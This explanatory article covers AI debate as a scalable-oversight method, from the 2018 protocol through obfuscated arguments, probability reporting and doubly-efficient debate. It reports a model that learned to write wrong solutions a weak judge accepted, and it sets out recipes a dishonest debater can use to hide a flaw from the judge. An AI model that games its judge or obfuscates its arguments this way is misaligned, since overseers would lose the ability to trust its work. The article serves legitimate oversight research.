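# Debate protocols in which AI debaters report probabilities, and the problem of obfuscated arguments

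## Background: debate between AI systems, and where probabilities can enter it

AI debate is a method for training or checking AI systems in which two systems argue over the answer to a question and a weaker judge decides which one earns the reward. The judge can be a human or a smaller model standing in for one. Irving, Christiano and Amodei, then at OpenAI, proposed the method in *AI safety via debate* (2018). Some later versions require one debater to state how probable the other's claims are, to address the problem of long arguments that contain a flaw nobody can find.

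### Why a weak judge

In reinforcement learning, each answer a system produces receives a grade, called a reward, and training makes highly rewarded behaviour more frequent. A computer can grade the answer to a mathematics problem with a numerical solution, or a program that comes with tests. In *How to Have a Sensitive Debate*, Li, Xun and colleagues (2026) describe a task that a computer cannot grade, in which an AI agent carries out a research project in the quantitative social sciences. The instructions are loose, many decisions have several defensible options, and some requirements are unstated, such as not computing hundreds of subgroup statistics and then building the paper around the most surprising one. Even an expert would struggle to grade the finished work directly. Scalable oversight is the general problem of supervising systems whose work exceeds what the supervisor can check.

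*Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (Kenton, Janzer and colleagues, 2026) examines what happens when a weak judge grades a stronger model's answers during training. The researchers trained a model of the Gemini 2.5 Flash class on competition-style mathematics, with the smaller Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite as a fixed judge. The reward rose while the judge's verdicts agreed less and less with the correct answers, because the model was learning to write solutions that the judge wrongly accepted. When a second player criticised each solution before the verdict, the verdicts kept their quality for much longer, and accuracy on held-out problems peaked at 74.7%, compared with 72.6% without the critic. Training on the reference answers gave 77.3%. The gain from adding the critic was modest, and it depended on limiting the critic's word count. In preliminary runs without a limit, the critic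 won on almost every problem by writing at length.

An opponent does not always help the judge. In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) paired stronger debaters with weaker judges on programming and logic tasks. An opposing critic improved the judge's verdicts in three of the five pairings. In the other two, the critic was about as good as the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones, so it had little to offer.

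### The game of 2018

In the original form of debate, two debaters see the same question and each states an answer. The answers may be the same. The debaters then take turns making short statements, up to a fixed limit. The judge reads the exchange and names a winner according to an instruction, such as to prefer the debater who said the most useful true thing. The game is zero-sum, so one debater's gain is the other's loss, and each debater tries to maximise its probability of winning.

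Irving and colleagues illustrate the game with a choice of holiday. Alice recommends Alaska, and Bob recommends Bali, which sounds warmer. Alice objects that the traveller's passport will not arrive in time for Bali. Bob replies that an expedited service takes only two weeks. If Alice had dropped the passport objection and switched her recommendation to Hawaii, she should have lost, because Bali was a sufficient answer to Alaska. The debate follows one line of argument and leaves out everything else one might say about beaches and weather. The tree of all possible points and counterpoints is much too large to show anyone, and the hope is that two strong opponents will steer the debate into the branch that decides the question.

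That hope depends on lying being harder than refuting a lie in this game, which the three researchers call an empirical claim. They tested it on a small scale with pictures of handwritten digits. The judge, an image classifier, saw only six pixels of each picture. With six random pixels, it named the digit correctly 59.4% of the time. When an honest debater and a lying one took turns choosing the pixels, and the liar had to commit to a false digit in advance, the honest debater won on 88.9% of the pictures.

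### Splitting a question until the judge can rule

*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2026) uses code review to show how a debate can reduce a large question to a small one. Alice has written a long, complex change to a program, and she and Bob debate whether it is correct. Bob claims that one function returns the wrong value on a particular input. Alice traces the function step by step on that input and argues that the value is right. Bob disputes one step of the trace, a call to a library function, which he claims does not behave as Alice said. Alice cites the library's documentation. Bob answers that the production environment runs a different version of the library than the one documented. The judge now has to look up only one version number and does not need to understand the rest of the code.

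Theorists describe this narrowing as recursive debate. A debater splits a claim into subclaims, one of these becomes the new topic, and a debater splits it again, until the judge can rule on what is left. The width q is the number of subclaims per split, and the depth d is the number of successive splits. With q = 10 and d = 4, the full tree of splits would end in 10,000 claims, of which the judge rules on one. Each split also needs a rule for combining the answers to its subclaims. In a proof, every subclaim must hold. For a claim about a research literature, the rule might be that most of the papers must support it.

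Counting prime numbers is an example in which every step is exact. Alice states how many primes are below 2ⁿ and how many of them are in the lower half of the range, which fixes the number for the upper half. Bob picks the half whose count he says is wrong, and Alice splits that half in the same way. After n splits, one number remains, and the judge tests whether it is prime. Here q is 2 and d is n. For n = 20, twenty splits reduce about a million numbers to one.

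Two guarantees matter for any such protocol (the rules of the debate together with its payoffs). Completeness means that an honest debater with a true answer can win, whatever the opponent does. Soundness means that a debater with a false answer cannot profit, because the opponent has a strategy that prevents it. The prime count has both. If Alice's total is right and she stays honest, every smaller count she gives is also right, so Bob can only lead the judge to a number about which she is right. If her total is wrong, at least one of her two halves must be wrong, since correct halves would add up to the correct total. Bob can therefore choose a wrong half each time, until only one number is left and Alice is wrong about it. A protocol can have one guarantee without the other. If the judge always ruled against Alice, for example, the debate would be sound but useless, because she could not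 win even with a true answer.

In the proofs, the judge is an oracle, a function that takes a single question and returns yes or no. The debaters and the protocol can query it but cannot look inside it, and a good protocol requires few queries. The oracle's answers are correct by definition, but actual judges make mistakes. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026) describes people as relying on prior beliefs, intuitions and biases, which an advanced system may learn to exploit.

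### How far the judge's reach extends

With ideal debaters, a judge with limited computing power can settle very hard questions. If the judge is an algorithm that runs in polynomial time, its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the question's length. Alone, it can answer only questions in the class P, which contains the questions such an algorithm can solve. If one system, Alice, can show it a piece of evidence, it can handle the class NP, where every "yes" answer has a proof the judge can check quickly. A reply from her opponent, Bob, adds another layer, because Alice now needs a statement that convinces the judge whatever Bob replies. Further turns add more layers of the same kind.

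Irving and colleagues showed that for any problem in PSPACE, there is a polynomial-time judge for which optimal play in a debate with a polynomial number of turns yields the right answer. PSPACE is the class of problems that a computer can solve with an amount of memory polynomial in the length of the question, however long the computation takes. One example is deciding whether the first player can win from a given position in Go, assuming perfect play and a limit on the number of moves. The two debaters play the game out, and the judge checks that they followed the rules and counts the score.

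The mathematics of debate is older than its use in AI. Li and colleagues point to 1981 work by Chandra and co-authors, in which provers with unbounded computing power convince a polynomial-time verifier. More recently, *Debate is efficient with your time* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2026) proves that for problems debate can efficiently decide, the number of bits the judge needs to inspect grows only logarithmically with the input's length.

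The 2018 theorem assumes that debaters have unlimited computation. In the prime-counting example, Bob needs it to find which half Alice got wrong, because the best counting method that the 2018 paper cites takes roughly 2^(n/2) time, which is infeasible for large n. With ordinary resources, Bob would know that he should object but would have to guess where. Irving and his co-authors offered the result as an analogy and did not expect trainable systems to solve every problem in PSPACE. Brown-Cohen and colleagues call the assumption of unlimited computation too strong in their prover-estimator paper.

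### The judge's confidence, a debater's statement, a debater's forecast

In the game described so far, the only probability is each debater's chance of winning. Later designs add numbers that are all called "confidence" or something similar, but they belong to different players and affect the payoffs differently.

A judge who is 75% sure can divide the reward accordingly instead of declaring one winner. In the experiment by Kenton and colleagues, the judge model voted eight times on each debate and each debater's reward was its share of the votes, so six votes out of eight gave one debater 0.75 and the other 0.25. The 2018 paper had already given a reason for graded payoffs. A Go player who is behind will start a risky fight because the size of the defeat does not matter, and a losing debater could gamble in the same way with a misleading argument. A graded score discourages gambles that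 make the debater's average outcome worse.

Kovařík and Carey (2019) model AI debate mathematically in *(When) Is Truth-telling Favored in AI Debate?* The world is a long list of features, each with a value between 0 and 1. The question's true answer is also between 0 and 1 and depends on some of these features. Each debater names an answer, then they take turns truthfully revealing features, and the judge uses these to update a belief about the answer. A debater's payoff is the distance from the judge's final belief to the opponent's answer, minus the distance from that belief to the debater's own. If Alice said 0.9, Bob said 0.3 and the judge ends at 0.7, Alice gets 0.4 − 0.2 = 0.2 and Bob gets −0.2.

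Debaters in this model earn reward for answers close to the judge's final belief, which may not be close to the truth. Honesty wins if the answer depends on no more features than one debater has turns to reveal, since either debater can then show the judge everything relevant. Debate can fail on other questions. Suppose the question is whether an odd number of certain yes-or-no features are "yes", with each feature equally likely to be "yes" or "no". The judge's belief stays at one half until every feature is revealed. If neither debater alone has enough turns to reveal them all, the best answer for both is one half, which is certainly wrong because the true answer is either yes or no.

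Researchers have tried several formulas for turning the judge's confidence into a reward. *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (2024) compares the confidence itself, its logarithm, its log-odds and a plain win or loss, and uses the first for its final results. In *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts*, Michael, Mahdi and colleagues (2023) scored human debaters by the logarithm of the judge's final probability for their answer. The judges, who had not read the stories under discussion, reached the right answer in 84% of debates, compared with 74% when they could talk only to one adviser, who argued for the wrong answer half of the time.

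Debaters can also report credences, which are the probabilities they assign to claims being true. Irving, Christiano and Amodei suggested this for arguments that combine many weak pieces of evidence. In ordinary debate, Bob could defeat such an argument from Alice by attacking its weakest part. If Alice must state her confidence in each point, Bob can attack a weak point only if she has overstated her confidence in it. They did not give a formula for how much to penalize an overstatement.

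Some systems ask models for a confidence score but don't reward or penalise them for it. *Enhancing Multi-Agent Debate System Performance via Confidence Expression* (2025) contains a prompt that tells each model in a discussion to end with a confidence score from 0 to 100 and to look harder at answers with low scores. These scores can be informative if the models happen to report honestly, but nothing in the prompt penalises a model for writing 95 every time.

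The payoff can instead depend on how well a debater's own probabilities match later answers in the debate. In the prover-estimator protocol, from June 2025, one debater assigns probabilities to the other's subclaims. Those probabilities are then compared with answers given later in the debate, the last of which comes from the judge. A bad estimate can therefore lower the payoff of the debater who made it, and the judge need not state a confidence level.

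### Calibration and the Brier score

Weather forecasters and statisticians have long had ways to grade stated probabilities. A forecaster is calibrated if about 80% of the claims they give a probability of 80% turn out to be true, and likewise for every other probability. The Brier score is the average squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, where a true claim counts as 1 and a false one as 0. Lower scores are better.

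Suppose a debater knows that eight of ten subclaims are true but cannot tell which eight. If the debater gives each subclaim a probability of 0.8, each true one contributes (1 − 0.8)² = 0.04 and each false one contributes 0.8² = 0.64. The total is 1.6, so the Brier score, which is the average, is 0.16. Stating either 1.0 or 0.6 for all ten would give a worse score of 0.20. In general, if a share p of the claims is true and the debater gives each claim the probability s, the score is p(1 − p) + (s − p)². The debater can influence only the second term, which is zero when s equals p.

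A scoring rule is called proper if honest reporting gives the best expected score. The logarithmic score is proper, and Michael and colleagues used it to score their judges. Each judge received the logarithm of the probability they placed on the correct answer, minus a small penalty for each extra round. The judges were fairly well calibrated overall but overconfident when they felt most certain.

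A debater can be calibrated without knowing which subclaims are false. The debater who said 0.8 ten times is calibrated, and has accurately reported how many of the ten subclaims are false. A debater who could identify the two false ones would also be calibrated, but would give them 0 and the other eight 1, for a Brier score of 0.

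## 2020: human debates reveal arguments whose flaw nobody can find

In the second half of 2019, a team at OpenAI began to test debate with people in the role of the AI systems. Barnes, Christiano and colleagues explain why in *Writeup*, using the example of a hired physicist. A physicist who is paid according to how good the answers look to a layperson has a reason to be lazy and sometimes wrong. A reward based on human judgement would give the same incentive to an AI system that knows more physics than its judges. Rules that make human experts answer honestly might therefore also work for training AI systems.

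By the end of 2020, the team had rules against most of the tricks it had encountered, but it had not solved the problem of obfuscated arguments. Both debaters know such an argument is flawed, but neither can find the flaw.

### Who debated, and about what

Two people who understood a physics problem debated it in front of a judge who did not. One defended the correct answer honestly, and the other defended a clearly worse answer by whatever means worked. The problems came from the book *Thinking Physics* and required a careful grasp of concepts but little calculation. One is whether the water level falls, stays the same or rises when a floating ice cube with a large air bubble inside melts. The team looked for problems that attentive laypeople often get wrong and that no single argument settles. A problem about slinkies, the coiled spring toys, was unsuitable because nobody on the team could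 find a compelling explanation for the behavior seen in videos, so the debaters had no reasoning to offer a judge.

In the earliest debates, the two sides took turns writing up to 350 characters of free text. The judges were workers on Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks, and they tended to rush. Even smart, motivated judges who spent about an hour on a debate and could question the debaters did not reliably find the right answer. The team then aimed for judges to be right more than 90% of the time after at most ten minutes of reading. The researchers wanted dishonest answers to be at a fundamental disadvantage, so a small statistical advantage for honesty would not have been enough.

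To pass screening, later judges had to score five out of five on critical reasoning. They also had to get at least one easy physics question wrong, so that the debate problems would still be hard for them.

### Rules against evasion and ambiguity

Dishonest debaters did well in free-text debates by being evasive. In one debate about an iceberg, the honest side asked whether the water level would stay the same if the density of the ice varied. The dishonest side pretended not to know what "varied" meant and asked its own question. The team therefore replaced free text with a form of recursive debate, split into rounds. In each round, both debaters support their position with two to four claims, in at most 250 characters, and then object to parts of the other's argument. A debater can concede an objection or challenge it. One challenged objection becomes the topic of the next round, and the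 judge decides the whole debate based on the last round.

With so little text, ambiguous words became a problem. In one debate, the dishonest side argued that "the iceberg" floats lower once its air has escaped, so its displacement (the volume of water it pushes aside) increases and the tub overflows. The dishonest debater switched between two meanings of "the iceberg", using whichever suited the step under attack. If it means only the ice, its displacement does increase, but this does not make the water spill over. If it includes the air bubble, an increase would make the water spill over, but there is no increase.

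The team's answer was cross-examination. The rules call for saving a copy of each debater at each statement, and the opponent can later ask that copy what a word meant. The copy does not know which step the debate has moved to, so it cannot pick the meaning that suits that step. If it always gives the same meaning, one of the two steps is false, and the honest debater attacks that step. If its answers vary, the opponent can repeat the question about ten times and show the judge a contradiction.

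In a podcast interview with Filan (2021), Barnes said she had first wanted debaters to write down in advance every claim they might need, but the list would have been far too long. Her colleague Chelsea Voss, who knew a similar device from complexity theory, suggested cross-examining a version of the debater that had not seen the later debate. Nobody can copy a human debater, so people imitated this by replaying the debate from the ambiguous statement or by calling in a teammate who had seen the debate only up to that statement. In theory, cross-examination extends the problems debate can solve from PSPACE to NEXP, a class that includes problems whose proofs are exponentially long. The theorem again assumes debaters with unlimited computation.

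Dishonest debaters could stall by repeatedly steering the debate back to the same question, so another rule deducted a small part of a debater's score for choosing the next topic. Barnes explained to Filan that an honest debater who knows where the mistake is can accept several deductions, because the debate will reach the mistake and the win will more than make up for the lost points. A dishonest debater whose opponent has made no mistake loses points without gaining anything. The rule works only if the honest debater knows where the mistake is.

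### Two pipes and a perpetual motion machine

Barnes played both debaters on a question comparing how far water squirts from two pipes. She believed that without friction the water had to squirt equally far from both, since otherwise someone could build a perpetual motion machine, but when arguing the honest side she did not know where the flaw in the opposing argument was.

The dishonest side could use Bernoulli's principle to argue for a difference. By this principle, the pressure in a fluid at constant height is lower where the fluid flows faster, which suggests that the pressure is higher in one of the two pipes. The dishonest side could then argue that the water from that pipe should go further, because higher pressure makes water squirt further.

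Barnes was fairly sure this was wrong. Bernoulli's principle assumes that no energy is lost, and without energy loss the answer had to be "equally far". Still, she could not say which step failed. She was playing both sides, so the dishonest debater was not hiding knowledge of the flaw.

A judge might have found the perpetual motion argument simpler and more convincing. Barnes and colleagues did not want to depend on that, because the judge would have had to weigh two large arguments against each other, which debate is supposed to avoid.

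A year later, in December 2020, Barnes and Christiano, in *Debate update*, described the problem in general terms. Both debaters know that the conclusion is false, and three conditions hold:

- A small number of flawed steps makes the argument invalid. If many steps were flawed, the honest debater would soon hit one by picking steps at random.
- The argument is too large to search. In a short argument, someone could check every step.
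- Neither debater knows where the flaws are. The honest debater can say only that each step has a small chance of being wrong.

Irving and others had raised the theoretical possibility of arguments whose flaw nobody can find years earlier. In 2020, researchers observed that people could often construct such arguments in ordinary language. As far as they could tell, they could construct one for every physics question they had been studying.

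### A number that is certainly composite

Prime numbers provide a cleaner example than pipes. A number is composite if it has factors other than 1 and itself, and a computer can show that a number is composite without finding any of them. By Fermat's little theorem, dividing 2^(p−1) by an odd prime p leaves a remainder of 1. Dividing 2^90 by 91 leaves 64, so 91 is composite, but this calculation doesn't reveal its factors, 7 and 13. The Miller-Rabin test refines this idea and is fast even for numbers with hundreds of digits, while nobody knows a fast way to factor such numbers on ordinary computers. RSA-2048, the number in Barnes and Christiano's example, has 617 digits and is the product of two large primes.

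Suppose Alice claims that RSA-2048 is prime. Any composite number has a prime factor no larger than its square root, and RSA-2048 has exactly one in that range. In the strategy that Brown-Cohen and colleagues describe, Alice divides the range into, say, ten intervals and claims for each one that it contains no factor. Nine of these claims are true. Bob has run the Miller-Rabin test, so he knows that one claim is false, but he doesn't know which. Whatever interval he picks, Alice divides it into ten smaller ones and makes the same claim about each. To keep picking the interval that contains the factor, Bob would have to factor the number.

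Bob's case rests on a proof that the test works, which consists of a lemma and a step from the lemma to the conclusion. Alice can also say that this proof contains an error she cannot locate, just as Bob says about her intervals. If the debate examines both arguments in more detail, Bob's steps hold every time and Alice's hold almost every time.

Barnes and Christiano did not expect debate to fail in this case. A proof that a primality test works is fairly short, and Bob could argue that a mistake in it would be much easier to find than a factor of RSA-2048. One reader of their post asked why the judge could not verify every step of the honest proof, which seems a fair objection for this example. The two arguments also look so different that a judge could learn to distrust the one about intervals. The physics arguments were more worrying because the researchers saw no such difference between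 the honest and dishonest ones.

### The odds of finding the flaw by guessing

Suppose Alice splits a false claim into q subclaims, exactly one of which is false, then splits the false one in the same way, and so on for d splits. Bob cannot tell which subclaim is false, so he has a 1/q chance of picking it at the first split. If he picks a true one, Alice can support it with true subclaims from then on, and the debate will never reach the flaw. His chance of guessing right at all d splits is 1/q^d, or 1 in 1,000 for q = 10 and d = 3. Otherwise, the judge checks a true claim and Alice wins with a false answer.

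RSA-2048 is far worse. There are about 10^308 numbers below its square root, so Bob would need some 308 correct guesses in a row.

If there is enough computation for the judge to examine all 1,000 final claims in the smaller example, the debate is unnecessary. As Barnes and Christiano point out, both debaters could write out their whole arguments, and a model trained to imitate a human checker could read them.

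The number of flaws matters as much as the size of the argument. Suppose the conclusion could be false only if at least 100 of the 1,000 final claims were false. If it were false, a random path would end at a false claim at least 10% of the time, and 22 independent paths would have at least a 90% chance of finding one. Barnes and Christiano concluded that debate can be trusted only when an argument is small enough, or robust enough against single errors, for a random search to expose it if it is false.

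A liar can also start with several errors and spread them across many parts of the argument. In an example from Barnes and colleagues, the debaters count how many numbers in a long interval have some property, as in the prime count of the 2018 paper. They can count exactly in short intervals but only estimate in longer ones. Suppose Alice's total is 8 too high. She estimates the count for each half and adds half of the excess to each estimate, so each half is about 4 too high on average. Bob's estimates are too rough to show which half is worse. After ten such splits there are 1,024 intervals, with roughly eight errors among them. If Bob chooses at random each time, he reaches an error in about 1 of 128 debates.

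A dishonest debater can build an obfuscated argument without knowing which of its steps is false. Barnes and Christiano give a recipe, which is easiest to follow in formal logic. Alice wants to defend a false claim F. She picks some claim A that is as likely to be true as false, and asserts both "A" and "if A, then F". An if-then claim is false only when its first part is true and its second part is false. Since F is false, the false assertion is "if A, then F" when A is true, and "A" when A is false. Exactly one of the two assertions is false, and someone who does not know whether A is true cannot tell which.

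Alice can repeat the trick on each half. To defend A, she picks another claim B that is 50% likely and asserts "if B, then A" and "if (if B, then A), then A". Both are true if A is true. If A is false, exactly one of them is false, and which one depends on B. After ten rounds she has 1,024 assertions, one of which is false, and each is equally likely to be the false one.

In physics debates, the debater looks for a subclaim that sounds like something an honest person would say. The subclaim should probably be true if the debater's answer is right, and about 50% likely to be true if the answer is wrong. It must also be substantial enough that, if it is false, assuming it helps support the answer. After many rounds, the debater is either defending something true or has collected enough false assumptions to defend nearly anything.

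### What if the honest debater states probabilities?

Under the 2019 rules, an argument stood if the opponent could not show a flaw in it. Bob might do better to say that each of his opponent's ten steps is 90% likely, but that the conclusion is false. If exactly one step is false and he has no clue which, his credences are perfectly calibrated. He does not have to accuse a particular step, which would be wrong nine times out of ten, or concede an argument that he knows is wrong. This is the case for letting debaters state credences even when nothing rewards or penalises them for accuracy.

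However, ten credences of 90% don't determine how likely the conclusion is, even if we assume that it needs all ten steps. If errors in different steps are independent, the chance that all ten are true is 0.9^10, about 35%. If exactly one step is always false, the chance is zero. If the steps are either all true or all false, it is 90%. Bob's statement therefore depends on his knowing that at least one step must be false, which he can't get from the ten credences alone. He knows it because he knows that the conclusion is false, but whether the conclusion is false is what the judge is trying to decide.

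Now suppose that Alice is honest and all ten of her steps are true. A dishonest Bob can still say the same sentence. The judge, who initially considers the two situations equally likely, checks one step at random and finds that it holds. This result is certain if the argument is sound and 90% likely if it is obfuscated, so the probability that the argument is obfuscated falls from 50% to 0.9/1.9, about 47%. With one false step in 1,000, it falls only to 49.97%.

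The judge has no good policy here, because believing Bob lets a dishonest debater defeat any long true argument with a single sentence, and ignoring him lets obfuscated arguments win. The debater faces no penalty for saying that sentence in either case, which is the decisive objection to credences that do not affect anyone's score.

Something similar happened in the physics examples. Barnes and Christiano published argument trees for an iceberg problem, a train on a circular track and a ball on a string. Each node in these trees contains a question, its honest answer and its dishonest answer. The dishonest answers below a node are supposed to imply the dishonest answer at that node. In one tree, for instance, two "yes" answers are meant to establish that something speeds up. At the early branching points, it was unclear which half of the tree contained the mistake, and the researchers saw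 no easier way to find it than to look at every node.

A reader commented that the honest debater's probabilities in the ball example were what someone would give if they knew only that the overall claim was false and spread the doubt equally over its parts. The probabilities therefore did not help the judge decide where to look. The reader also asked whether other experts had tried to find the flaw. One of the researchers replied that they had not tested this systematically and would be excited to see someone do it.

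The evidence from these debates is limited, because the posts do not report how often judges were right or how often obfuscated arguments won. Barnes told Filan that the team had constructed some such arguments and looked them over, and that this was not a robust experimental demonstration. She might have sensed that a mechanics argument was suspicious, for example because it tracked forces where an energy argument would have been simpler, but in quantum physics she would have had no idea what a reasonable strategy looks like. In 2025 she thought it plausible that her recipe does not work for arbitrary claims.

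### Scoring the probabilities

Barnes and Christiano used a proper scoring rule based on how much the evidence favours one debater's probabilities over the other's, because simply rewarding whoever turns out closer to the truth would encourage exaggeration. Suppose a claim is 98% likely and the honest debater says so, while the dishonest debater says 99.99%. The dishonest debater would be closer to the truth 98% of the time. Under the logarithmic score, the exaggeration gains ln(0.9999/0.98), about 0.02, when the claim is true, but loses ln(0.02/0.0001), about 5.3, when it is false. On average, exaggerating changes the dishonest debater's score by 0.98 × 0.02 − 0.02 × 5.3, or about −0.09 per claim.

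This calculation requires someone who can tell how likely the claim is. For comparison, Barnes and Christiano drew parts of some honest argument trees, which already had around 30 nodes when less than half filled in. Another tree, about three icebergs, took more than 20 nodes to reach a final claim in just one branch. The debaters' largest disagreement on any final claim was between roughly 100% and 96%. A debater who knew only that one of 25 claims was false would also give each of them 96%, so doubt of this size does not look dishonest.

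The judge often had to be at least 99% confident in such a claim to side with the honest debater. A threshold like this follows from the logarithmic score. If "roughly 100%" means 99.9%, the higher probability scores 0.04 more than the lower one when the claim is true and 3.7 less when it is false. Its expected score is therefore better only if the judge thinks the claim is at least 98.9% likely. Barnes and Christiano thought it was probably unreasonable to expect a judge to be this confident, and a layperson ruling on a point about buoyancy rarely will be.

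The rules also had to handle claims that depend on each other. Suppose the honest debater is certain that A and B are not both true but does not know which is false. Giving each a 50% probability would imply a 25% chance that both are true if the claims were treated as independent. The rules therefore required debaters to take their opponent's earlier answers as given when answering. The honest debater says that A is 50% likely and that B is 0% likely if A is true, which correctly implies a 0% chance that both are true.

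For ten steps with exactly one error, the same rule produces the sequence 9/10, 8/9, 7/8 and so on down to 1/2 for the ninth step and 0 for the tenth. These probabilities imply with certainty that the argument fails, but they don't locate the error. Nine times out of ten, the tenth step is true because the error came earlier. In those cases, a judge who checks only the tenth step would see the honest debater giving 0% to a true claim. A dishonest opponent could also report the same sequence against a sound argument.

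### Other remedies, and the replies to them

Judges might struggle to recognise obfuscated arguments by their features, because honest arguments in the physics debates often had the same ones. Both were often long, failed if any one of many steps failed, and differed from people's actual reasons for believing the conclusion. Experts reach answers through concepts and shortcuts that a layperson lacks, and justifying every shortcut can make an argument long and fragile. Barnes and Christiano think experts can justifiably be 90% confident in many more answers than they could support, at that confidence and in a reasonable time, with an explicit argument whose every step a layperson can verify.

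An honest debater might instead try to convince the judge that the opponent would have found a flaw if there were one. This works for the proof of a primality test. In other cases the claim may be untrue, or the debater may not know whether it is true, or may know it only from long experience with similar problems, which is hard to put into an argument.

The reader who had commented on the ball example suggested a second debate about whether the dishonest side's argument was obfuscated. One of the researchers agreed that this was the obvious next step but expected the same difficulty. An expert might be suspicious because, after working on many similar physics problems, one approach feels messy and another feels clean. Debate checks reasoning step by step, so it is poorly suited to knowledge that comes from seeing patterns in many examples.

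For such knowledge, Barnes and Christiano were considering a method called imitative generalisation, or "learning the prior". In an example Barnes gave Filan, every husky in the training pictures stands in snow, so an ordinary image classifier may learn that snow means husky. In imitative generalisation, a computer searches for written instructions that help people label the training pictures correctly, and people also judge how plausible the instructions are. They would reject "snow means husky" and accept a description of a fluffy, wolf-like dog. A debater could then appeal to instructions that had passed this test instead of defending a hunch from scratch in every debate. Barnes said nobody yet had a practical version. The instructions would have to be as easy to optimise as a neural network and still make sense to people.

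Iterated amplification, in which a model learns to answer hard questions by combining answers to easier ones, also has this problem. If a question is broken into parts that the model cannot answer, the final answer may be wrong. One of the researchers wrote that they could not always detect this without unpacking the entire tree of subquestions.

Another reader made the most direct proposal, which was for each debater to write out a complete argument, in language the judge understands, before the debate begins. The opponent could then quote any passage and demand the sentences that support it, and the honest side should be able to find either a contradiction or an unsupported statement. One of the researchers replied that this works and is close to how debate would probably run in practice, but only if the argument is short enough for the debaters to write down. For debaters limited to polynomial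 time, the method covers the class MA, in which a polynomial-time checker that may use random numbers can verify a written proof. The 2018 theorem covered PSPACE, where the full argument can be exponentially long.

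## 2023 and 2024: avoiding obfuscation by writing the whole argument out

An obfuscated argument succeeds because the honest debater cannot check all of its steps. In *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate*, Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras (2023) consider problems where the honest debater can check every step. They prove that the honest debater then wins even against an opponent with unlimited computation.

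The name refers to two limits on effort. The honest debater must be able to win with little more work than solving the problem would take without a debate, and the judge must do far less work than that. The 2018 model did not limit the debaters' effort, so a protocol could count as a success even if the honest debater had to search through every possible solution to win.

### Halving a computation

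The warm-up protocol checks the output of a program. Alice claims that the program answers "yes" after T steps, and Bob disputes this. Alice gives the program's complete state (its memory contents and its place in the instructions) at the midpoint, after T/2 steps. Bob picks the half that he says is wrong, Alice gives the state at the midpoint of that half, and so on. After about log₂ T rounds (about 20 for a million steps), only two neighbouring states remain. The judge checks whether one step of the program leads from the first to the second.

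Consider a program that starts with 7 and, in each of eight steps, doubles the number and keeps the last two digits. It produces 14, 28, 56, 12, 24, 48, 96 and 92. Suppose Alice claims the result is 72. She says the number after four steps is 17, which does lead to 72 in four more steps. Bob has run the program and knows the number should be 12, so he disputes the first half. Alice now says the number after two steps is 28. That is right, so Bob picks steps three and four. She correctly gives 56 for step three, which leaves her claiming that doubling 56 gives a number ending in 17. The judge does this one calculation and rules against her.

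When Alice's answer is false, Bob picks the first half if her midpoint is wrong and the second half if it is right, so the remaining stretch always contains the error. Completeness and soundness hold for the same reason as in the prime-counting example from the 2018 paper. The difference is that Bob has time to run the part of the program in each half, whereas he had no fast way to count the primes in each half.

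### Writing out every step

The judge in the warm-up protocol has to read complete states, which is slow if the program uses a lot of memory. In another version, Alice writes out the whole computation, Bob points to one step, and the judge reads only that step and whatever it depends on. To defend the false result above, Alice might write 7, 14, 28, 56, 17, 34, 68, 36, 72. Seven of her eight steps are correct, so a random guess would have a 1 in 8 chance of finding the error, but Bob can find it by redoing the eight doublings. A flaw could stay hidden only in a step he couldn't check, and the protocol covers only problems without such steps.

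The judge needs to read very little. In *Debate is efficient with your time*, Brown-Cohen and colleagues count the bits the judge reads for a computation built from s simple two-input logic gates. The judge reads Bob's pointer to a gate, Alice's value for that gate and the values of its two inputs. This comes to log₂ s + 3 bits, or 23 bits for about a million gates.

### Human judgement as part of the program

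The program can also be a set of instructions in ordinary language, some of which require human judgement. In this model, the judge is a simple procedure that can ask people questions, and an oracle represents their answers. The debaters consult the oracle by predicting what a person would say, so only the judge's questions take up people's time.

Brown-Cohen and colleagues give the example of a language model that drafts contracts, where a misplaced comma can cost millions. During training, a human rater would have to look at only the same small number of sentences, however long the contract is. After training, the two models, Alice and Bob, still debate without a human, and users trust Alice's output unless Bob objects. Classical proof systems with a single prover do not work for all programs that consult an oracle such as the human rater, although *How to Avoid Debate* (Chen, Kalai and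 Xi, 2026) later gave single-prover protocols for some of them.

Because people disagree, the main theorem allows the oracle's answers to be random, and a debater then has to state probabilities. Suppose Alice is reviewing the research on whether caffeine helps students learn, and she must leave out studies with clear methodological flaws. For each study, she states how likely a person is to see such a flaw. If she says 3/4 and Bob objects, the judge asks human raters whether they see one. Alice wins if the share who do is close enough to 3/4, and otherwise Bob wins.

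If Bob does not object, the debate needs a definite answer to continue. A copy of each debater names a number between 0 and 1 without seeing the other's number. The protocol adds the two numbers, drops any whole-number part, and records "yes" if the result is at most 0.75. The result is random if either number is random, so a dishonest debater cannot control it.

The theorem requires that small errors in the stated probabilities have only a small effect on the outcome. If every probability is off by at most δ, the chance of a final "yes" must change by at most K times δ, for some number K. In the conference version of the paper, Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras (2024) compare two questions about a large group's yes-or-no answers. If one person answers differently, the share of "yes" answers hardly changes, but the number of "yes" answers switches between odd and even.

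In the table of resource requirements, S is the amount of memory the program uses and l is the length of one question to the oracle. O(T log T) means at most a fixed multiple of T log T, and O(1) means a number that does not grow with T.

| Protocol | Honest debater's time | Judge's time | Questions to people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Midpoints | O(T log T) | O(S log T) | O(1) |
| Whole computation written out | O(T log T) | O(l log T) | O(1) |
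| Random human answers | O(K² T log T) | O(K² + l log T) | O(K²) |

When answers are random, an honest debater wins at least 60% of the time, and the judge can raise this rate by repeating the debate and taking the majority result. In the 2018 model, the number of human judgements could grow with T.

The number of questions does not grow with T, but it can still be very large. For K = 1, the proof requires Alice's probability to be within 1/600 of the raters' share, and the judge collects 192 × 150² × ln 100 answers, about 20 million, to check one disputed step. Using the protocol in practice would require a much looser tolerance. The number of answers also grows with K², so once K reaches √T, the protocol saves no human judgements. The researchers also verified the theorem, with different constants, in Lean, a program for checking proofs.

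In this protocol, Alice can lose the debate because of the probabilities she states, since the judge can compare them with people's answers. That comparison requires a question that people can answer directly. Bob states no probabilities, and the protocol gives him no way to say that one of ten steps is wrong if he does not know which one.

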